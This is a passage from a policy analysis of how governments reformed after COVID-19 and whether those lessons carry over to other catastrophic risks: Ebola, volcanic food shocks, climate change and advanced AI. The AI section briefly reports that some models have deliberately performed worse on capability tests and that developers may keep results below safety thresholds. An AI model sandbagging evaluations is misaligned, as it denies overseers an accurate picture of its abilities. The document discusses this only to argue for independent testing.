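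The later course of the outbreaks is stronger evidence than the dates. Uganda had recorded 20 cases by 8 July, only five of them infected inside the country, and in August the WHO's expert committee praised its rapid control of the virus (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). The DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers there were following up only 79% to 84% of contacts each week, against a target of 95%. In three weeks of autumn, 63% of the deaths occurred outside treatment centres, so many patients had stayed at home, where they could infect their families.

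Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo faced the same virus under the same international rules and received the same alarm. Uganda had trained teams, an 84-bed treatment unit, stored supplies and recent experience of Ebola. The Congolese province of Ituri had armed conflict, hundreds of thousands of displaced people and, when the outbreak began, no standard Ebola treatment centre. On 21 May, somebody set fire to two treatment tents there while six patients were receiving care. A faster declaration by the World Health Organization could have done little about these conditions.

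Aid cuts may have made things worse. *The cost of blind spots* argues that closing USAID weakened the detection of outbreaks. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) more cautiously notes that other critics blame a slow WHO response or the remoteness of the area. Another outbreak suggests that the cuts are not the whole explanation. In September 2025, after USAID had closed, the DRC declared an outbreak of the Zaire species in another province, and it ended within three months with 64 cases. Standard tests detected that virus, and a vaccine existed for it. The province was also more peaceful, so the comparison cannot show how much the tests and vaccine helped and how much the relative peace did.

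The donors' early response followed the familiar cycle unusually quickly. According to Think Global Health, the African Union's health agency said on 28 May that pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week.

The outbreak also shows a gap in the Pandemic Agreement, which promises 20% of production only in a pandemic emergency. Bundibugyo has remained a PHEIC, so even if the agreement were in force, the DRC could share its virus and still have no claim to that 20%. This is why some developing countries want contracts that also cover smaller emergencies.

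### Reforms for catastrophes of every kind

All these reforms concern disease. Governments have done less about global catastrophic risks in general, and most of it consists of assessment.

The United States went furthest in law. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to report every ten years on catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the first assessment in October 2024. It covered nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, AI, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The law also requires a strategy for keeping civilians alive when basic services have failed, and an exercise to test it. Those tasks are harder than writing an assessment, and completing them would show much more about whether the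 country is better prepared.

Britain changed how it assesses national risks. It used to estimate how likely an event was within two years, but now uses five years for accidents and natural hazards. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 2% chance of occurring within two years and 4.9% within five, so the longer period makes it look more than twice as likely. But an event expected once in a thousand years still has only a 0.5% chance over five years, and ministers can easily ignore it. The government has also published more of its assessment and begun to analyse slow-moving risks separately.

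In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform", a set of procedures agreed in advance rather than a new organisation. He would have used them to convene governments, UN agencies, banks and companies in a crisis that hit several regions and sectors at once. Some states feared that the platform would give him too much power or duplicate existing bodies. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, asks him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing authority.

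For infectious disease, governments already had a treaty to amend, an organisation to run it and specialists with decades of proposals. They had very little of this for catastrophic risk in general, where they mostly produced reports. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory would predict.

### Stalled or slow?

Defenders of the Pandemic Agreement can fairly say that important treaties take years. The table compares the agreement with earlier ones on health and nuclear safety.

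| Agreement | Work began | Adopted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | After Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 |
| Revised International Health Regulations | 1995 | 2005 | 2007 |
| Tobacco control convention | 1999 | 2003 | 2005 |
| Framework for sharing influenza viruses | 2007 | 2011 | 2011 |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025, without its annex | Not yet |

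If negotiators finish the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes as long as it did for the tobacco convention, the agreement will take effect in early 2029, a little over seven years after work began. That is slower than the tobacco convention but faster than the revision of the health regulations. The influenza framework is the closest precedent, because it began when Indonesia refused to provide bird flu samples unless it received a share of the vaccines. It took four years, and it now has binding contracts with manufacturers.

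The same table partly supports the pessimists. Governments had been revising the health regulations for eight years when SARS struck in 2003, and they finished within two more. This suggests that a crisis speeds up negotiations while people still remember it, and memories of COVID-19 are fading. At the UN meeting in September 2026, wars and AI drew more attention than pandemics. The nuclear convention shows how quickly governments can act when they agree, but it mainly committed them to sharing information. PABS also calls for companies to give up very valuable products.

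The agreement looks delayed rather than abandoned. The American withdrawal and the shrinking budgets are stronger evidence of retreat. So far, the reforms have fared roughly in the order the theory predicts: the amended health rules are in force almost everywhere, the agreement is unfinished, and funding has fallen. These are only a few cases, though, and the amendments may have passed easily because they ask for so little.

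### Finding out what lasts

Researchers have to check whether a reform still works, as well as whether it is still in force. In 2022, for example, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. By the middle of 2025 the office had almost no staff, although the law was unchanged.

Researchers could study which reforms still work after the attention that produced them has faded, and whether governments can design reforms to last before it fades. They could list the reforms that governments proposed after SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19, including those that failed. For each one, they would record whether it still had legal force, money and staff after two, five and ten years, and whether anyone used it in the next emergency. They could then compare reforms that take effect by default with those that need ratification, and permanent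 funding with yearly budgets. They would also have to allow for how much each reform demanded, since weak rules may last because nobody has a reason to repeal them. Reforms after earthquakes, financial crises and nuclear accidents would add cases.

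## Which lessons carry over to other catastrophic risks?

Governments designed most of their reforms since 2020 for the next pandemic. The Cambridge agenda offers no way to check which of COVID-19's lessons also apply to other catastrophes. Any two disasters resemble each other in some respect, so resemblance alone is a poor reason to expect that what worked in one will work in the other.

### A test for transfer

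A better check has three steps:

1. Name the mechanism that made the lesson true for COVID-19.
2. Ask whether the other risk has the same mechanism.
3. Look for the same pattern in at least one other disaster, preferably one that resembles the other risk.

The lesson that governments should act early applies to climate change as well as COVID-19, but for a different reason. Each week of delay against COVID-19 did so much harm because infections grew exponentially. Global warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, at about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. People emit some 40 billion tonnes a year, so another year at that rate adds about 0.02°C. Acting early on the climate still matters because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, but a short burst of drastic effort would achieve far less than it can against an epidemic.

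The third step is needed because a mechanism that looks general can still depend on something specific to one virus or one decade. This is less likely if the same mechanism also appears in a banking crisis or a flood.

### How the risks differ

The table compares four risks. The food shock would follow a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, either of which could put enough sulphur or soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun and ruin harvests for years.

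| | Far deadlier pandemic | Global food shock | Extreme climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Weeks | Months until the first failed harvest | Decades, perhaps with abrupt shifts | Disputed, from hours to years |
| **Visibility** | Early cases may look like common illnesses | The cause is obvious, the size of the loss is not | Scientists have measured it for decades | Much of the evidence is inside companies |
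| **Adversary** | None, unless someone releases the germ on purpose | None after an eruption, enemy states after a war | None, though some industries and countries gain from delay | Criminals, rival states, possibly the AI itself |
| **Correcting mistakes** | Governments can change rules within weeks but can't undo spread | Farmers must wait for the next planting | Much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not copies that others hold |
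| **Institutions** | The WHO and binding rules on reporting | UN food agencies, and trade rules that allow export limits in a shortage | A treaty system with weak enforcement | Some national laws and institutes, no worldwide duty to report incidents |

### The search for shared drivers

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, have looked for what the worst risks have in common. In the briefing *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of the 302 hazards on an official list could grow into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses to pick ten. These include deadly pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear weapons, war between states and infrastructure failure. Respondents pointed out that the list lacked both climate change and AI, so the briefing treats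 those two separately, as processes that can make many other hazards worse.

The experts chose the ten hazards by level of agreement. All 26 people who rated war between states thought it could escalate, compared with 38 of the 77 who rated flash floods. A hazard needed only five answers to qualify, so five people who all agreed would have counted as much as 26. This may help explain why harmful algal blooms are on the list alongside nuclear war.

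Stauffer and colleagues then describe ten traits that these hazards tend to share, such as exponential growth, global reach and the power to overwhelm emergency services. They match each trait to a weakness in governance and a past disaster. For example, the West African Ebola epidemic illustrates poor preparedness, Hurricane Katrina illustrates overwhelmed services, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill illustrates how hard it is to make decisions under uncertainty. They hope institutions built around these traits could cope even with unforeseen hazards.

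Because each disaster on the list illustrates one weakness, the list doesn't show that any weakness recurs. The accounts of the disasters are more useful. They attribute failures during Ebola, COVID-19, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the European migrant crisis of 2015–16 to poor coordination, but the coordination problems were not all alike. At Fukushima, the operator, the regulators and the government didn't share information well, which better communication might have solved. In the migrant crisis, European governments had conflicting interests and pushed the burden onto their neighbours, so better communication might have done almost nothing to help.

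In a 2025 background review for the same project, Sundaram and Mani find that governments mostly manage catastrophic risks one hazard at a time, while weaknesses that several hazards could exploit get much less attention. They give the example of a moderate volcanic eruption near a busy shipping lane or a cluster of undersea cables, which could disrupt trade and communications around the world.

Avin and colleagues recommend investing in systems that several risks threaten, such as electricity, food and the sharing of information. This partly avoids the problem of transferring lessons from one risk to another, since people need electricity in every kind of disaster. But protecting a system against one risk may not protect it against the others. A power grid that is secure against hackers can still have too few people to run it when half the operators are ill.

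### One lesson to follow through: triggers agreed in advance

A trigger agreed in advance helps when officials are tempted to wait, because action then starts unless somebody stops it. The trigger requires an early signal that is hard to fake and an action that people are ready to carry out.

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes an automatic trigger that financial regulators adopted after the crisis of 2007–08. Regulators score large banks on how much damage their failure would do to the world economy. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Governments have kept this rule for more than a decade, so automatic triggers can outlast the crisis that produced them. It is harder to tell whether they prevent the next crisis. Some banks shrink their business at the end of the year, when regulators measure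 it, and expand again afterwards.

### A far deadlier pandemic

The mechanism carries over directly here, since officials would again receive ambiguous reports of a new disease and be tempted to wait. The possibility of a much deadlier germ also strengthens the case for a sensitive trigger. Suppose one in fifty new respiratory germs would do a hundred times as much harm as the others. The average harm would then be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100, or about three times that of an ordinary germ. Precautions would be worthwhile at about a third of the probability otherwise required, even though 49 alarms in 50 would concern an ordinary germ.

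If a pathogen were released deliberately, governments might treat the evidence as military intelligence and keep it secret, so a trigger that relied on states reporting to the WHO could fail. Signals from hospitals and laboratories in many countries would be harder to suppress.

COVID-19 also tested whether a whole territory can keep a pandemic out. Researchers who study global catastrophes use the term "refuge" for a place that would keep part of humanity alive, and they have proposed bunkers, submarines and even space colonies. Baum and Adams (2022) considered existing countries and states in *Pandemic Refuges*, a study for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They chose China and Western Australia, which had the lowest official case rates among the world's most populous countries, a group of promising island nations and the Australian states. The table shows official totals per 100,000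 people up to 18 January 2022.

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| Queensland | 3,547 | 0.7 |
| Victoria | 7,153 | 25.5 |
| United States | 19,553 | 254.9 |

China's figures may be too low, but Baum and Adams doubt that this changes the overall picture. Neither China nor Western Australia is an island, and China has the longest land border in the world. Both had strong central control, a cohesive population, and a determination to keep the virus out. Both also kept trading, which made them what Baum and Adams call "open" refuges. This was easier for Western Australia than for most places, because mining makes up nearly half its economy and iron ore can be shipped out without many people coming in. Its tourism industry suffered badly.

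The comparison has two weaknesses. Baum and Adams picked both places because they had succeeded, so the study can't show whether other places had the same advantages and failed. The date also makes Western Australia look more unusual than it was. Most of Australia had kept cases low until it relaxed its borders in December 2021, and a month later Queensland's death rate was only slightly higher than Western Australia's, though more deaths from that wave followed.

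How a refuge ends also matters. Western Australia opened its border in March 2022, when most of its people were vaccinated. China held out until December, when many of its oldest people still lacked a booster dose. The estimated 0.71 to 1.87 million excess deaths in the wave that followed equal roughly 50 to 130 per 100,000 people. That is a terrible toll for a few weeks, but far below the American rate of 405 for 2020 to 2022.

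Baum and Adams expect people to try harder to keep out a deadlier germ, although it could also disable the staff who run the quarantine. They suggest that a germ as infectious as Omicron might get into any refuge that isn't completely cut off. They also think COVID-19 gives only limited support for refuges against other catastrophes, and the second step of the test supports their caution. Closing a border can keep out infected travellers but not a warmer climate or a darkened sky, and it does little against software.

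### A global food shock

Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century. They cite estimates that such an eruption could cut the food supply of 1 to 2.9 billion people, and that a nuclear war could starve up to 5 billion. The one-in-six figure is the chance of an eruption, which would not necessarily cause a global catastrophe. Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted at about that magnitude in 1815 and caused hunger on several continents, but it killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

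Sundaram and Mani's review blurs this distinction. It cites an argument, which Mani co-wrote, that Toby Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for volcanoes is far too low compared with the one-in-six chance of a large eruption per century. But Ord was estimating the chance that a supervolcano would destroy humanity's long-term potential, which is much less likely. Even so, governments probably pay too little attention to large eruptions. The chance of one is only about 0.9% over the five years that Britain's risk assessment covers, and Stauffer and colleagues note that no global fund exists to prepare for them.

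A trigger would work well for an eruption. Satellites could measure the sulphur within days, leaving governments months to act before the first poor harvest. Governments could agree beforehand that, if the sulphur reached a certain amount, they would release money for hardier seeds and move grain from animal feed to people. False alarms would be rare because such eruptions are rare. Similar rules already exist on a small scale. In July 2020, a flood forecast in Bangladesh triggered the release of $5.2 million from a UN emergency fund before the river peaked. After a nuclear war, nobody would need a sensitive trigger, but some of the governments that had promised to act might no longer exist, and others would be very unlikely to send grain to an enemy.

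Hoarding passes all three steps of the test. When countries banned exports of masks in 2020, others had a reason to do the same before supplies ran out. The same thing happened with rice in 2007–08, when India and Vietnam restricted exports, importers rushed to buy, and the world price roughly tripled in about half a year despite a good harvest. A real shortage would give governments a far stronger reason to hoard, and existing trade rules would allow it.

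The speed of vaccine development doesn't carry over to a catastrophe that blocks sunlight. Vaccines removed much of the danger of COVID-19, but no invention could restore sunlight before the next harvest. People would have to live on stored food and whatever they could still grow or make.

### Extreme climate change

Triggers agreed in advance were useful in 2020 because they speed up the response to a new warning, but they are less useful for climate change. Governments have had strong evidence of climate change for decades, and most of the delay comes from the cost of acting and from disputes over who should pay.

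A trigger can still help in another way, by committing politicians to a policy before its costs arrive. Switzerland wrote one into its carbon levy on heating fuels, which rises if emissions miss a target. The levy rose from 12 francs a tonne in 2008 to 120 in 2022. The rule worked up to that rate, the highest the law allowed, but going further needed new political support, and in 2021 voters rejected a law that would have raised the limit.

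The lesson about late signals, such as full hospitals, carries over better, because the visible harm from warming also lags behind the harm already caused. Ice sheets respond to warming over centuries, so a government that waited for visible damage to them would act only after much more damage had become unavoidable.

### Advanced AI

Officials who receive an ambiguous warning about an AI system could easily behave as officials did in February 2020. They might not know how dangerous the system was, and they would face strong pressure not to disrupt a valuable industry over a false alarm. The reason for using triggers therefore applies to AI too, but a reliable signal is harder to find than it is for a virus, because AI companies and models can distort the measurements. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to keep its test results below a threshold, and some models have deliberately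 done worse on tests of their abilities.

Several AI companies have published thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. The companies write these rules, usually run the tests, and can change both. Regulators set the thresholds for banks, but banks still found ways to lower their scores. A trigger for AI would probably need outside testers who can make surprise checks, and a government that has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result.

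Even a good trigger could fail if a hazard spreads faster than governments can respond. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, it disrupted more than a third of the health service trusts in England and cost the NHS £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying an internet domain name. No committee of ministers could have met, agreed and acted in that time, so for hazards like this the people who run the systems need authority to act without waiting for permission.

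### Why warnings go unspoken and unheeded

A trigger works only if somebody raises the alarm. *Crying wolf*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, finds that people hesitate to warn of a danger because a false alarm could damage their reputation. This reluctance appeared for natural, technological and financial risks, in the United States and China, and among local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. It was stronger when a person would be the only one to speak up and when the evidence was speculative. A country that reports an outbreak faces much the same problem. The paper recommends letting experts give warnings anonymously. That would protect cautious scientists, but officials may find anonymous warnings easier to ignore.

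In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) studied the people who receive such warnings. From late 2019 through 2020, they interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. These included civil servants from Britain, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and campaign groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and the researchers grouped the answers into four themes.

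Most interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would work. In late 2019 a senior government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after 11 September 2001. Interviewees also described budgets that reward quick results and governments that put their own citizens first. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time for anything beyond the next task.

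They were more hopeful about their own influence. One described helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. The aide's boss neither understood the issue nor cared about it. Several also saw promise outside government, in professional standards, research funders and investors. They disagreed about whether the phrase "global catastrophic risk" helps. One hoped that generals would soon take it seriously, while another said it frightened senior leaders.

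Nathan and Hyams argue that catastrophic risks from new technology look more like one problem than many, because people in different fields described the same obstacles. They recruited a small sample through their own contacts and don't claim that it represents policymakers in general. The sample also covers only two technologies, so it can't show whether people who plan for famine face the same obstacles. For AI, the most worrying result may be that they list economic and strategic competition as obstacles in their summary but found no opportunities at that level.

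### Would a warning shot change anything?

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a warning shot would frighten governments into acting, but others think COVID-19 has shown this hope to be misplaced. After a pandemic that killed some 20 million people and may have begun in a laboratory, governments did not agree to ban research that makes dangerous viruses spread more easily. Few scientists do this research, and most of the money for it is public. The skeptics argue that if governments couldn't stop it, they are unlikely to restrain an industry with enormous sums and national prestige behind it.

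The example is weaker than it looks. Scientists disagree about how useful this research is, so the lack of a ban isn't clearly a failure to respond sensibly. In May 2025, President Trump also suspended federal funding for the kinds his government considered dangerous, but that was one country's decision and came more than five years after the pandemic began.

Optimists reply that governments handle some risks much better than others. Governments repaired their computers before the year 2000, helped to secure the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons after it collapsed, and pay astronomers to track asteroids. Pessimists accept this but answer that controlling AI is harder than any of those tasks and that COVID-19 was the closest precedent, so no plan should depend on governments doing better than they ever have.

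Chatham House takes a middle position, arguing that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting reform when the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers, experts in the field have authority, and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. It judges that the 2008 financial crisis met these conditions and COVID-19 did not. The table also includes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that released very little radiation.

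| Crisis | Who was harmed | Was the cause clear? | Who could coordinate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mainly the American nuclear industry | Yes | International Atomic Energy Agency | American reforms, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet Union and much of Europe | Yes, once Moscow admitted it | International Atomic Energy Agency | Two treaties within five months |
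| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All major economies | Largely | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Stricter bank rules and a new oversight board |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Computer users in 100 countries | Yes | National agencies only | British reforms, little internationally |
| COVID-19 | Every country | No, its origin is still disputed | The WHO, with few powers | Amended health rules, an unfinished agreement |

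The two nuclear accidents suggest that an institution isn't enough if the harm stays in one country. The table gives less support to the idea that the major powers must be harmed equally. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States but still led to treaties, while the major powers quarrelled over COVID-19 even though it hurt all of them. A clear cause seems more important, although five crises are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. The reasoning may also be circular, because an institution that succeeded will look in hindsight as if it had been ready.

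What the reforms demanded may matter as much as the conditions. The treaties after Chernobyl mainly committed governments to share information and offer help. Governments made similarly modest commitments when they amended the health rules after COVID-19, so Chatham House goes a little too far in saying that the pandemic produced "little or no" durable international architecture. Agreements that require a real sacrifice have been much harder to reach, as the dispute over sharing vaccines shows. The bank rules are the main exception in the table, but their costs fell on an industry that had just needed public money to survive, and poorer countries had little say in them.

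On this evidence, after a serious AI incident governments could well require such incidents to be reported, but would be much less likely to limit the building of powerful systems. After an attack that used AI, they might even decide they need more powerful AI for defence. If criminals used AI to help start an epidemic, investigators might never prove it, and the argument over the cause could last as long as the one over COVID-19's origin.

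Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, thought that people tend to learn too specific a lesson from a catastrophe. He was answering the suggestion that one which killed hundreds of millions might at least prepare the survivors for something worse, and he also thought this would be an extremely large loss to suffer for a lesson. The table supports the first point. Chernobyl led to nuclear treaties, the financial crisis led to bank rules, and COVID-19 has led mainly to reforms for disease. Even preparations for disease can be too specific, as with Britain's influenza plan and the Ebola tests of 2026. COVID-19 may therefore be evidence of how governments would respond to an AI disaster, but it has probably done little to prepare them for one.

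### Finding lessons that recur

Researchers could score every disaster on all ten weaknesses that Stauffer and colleagues describe, instead of using each disaster to illustrate one. They would have to record the mechanism behind each score, so that engineers failing to share information isn't counted as the same problem as governments having opposing interests. Two people could score each case separately to see how closely they agree.

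Research should examine which lessons recur across several kinds of disaster through the same mechanism, and which only appear to recur because people use the same words for different problems. Hoarding in a shortage, reluctance to warn, late signals and plans made for the previous disaster are good first candidates, because each has already turned up in more than one place. The cases should include disasters that people contained or avoided, such as SARS in 2003 and the computer failures expected in 2000, because a weakness that was just as common in those cases probably isn't what makes disasters worse.
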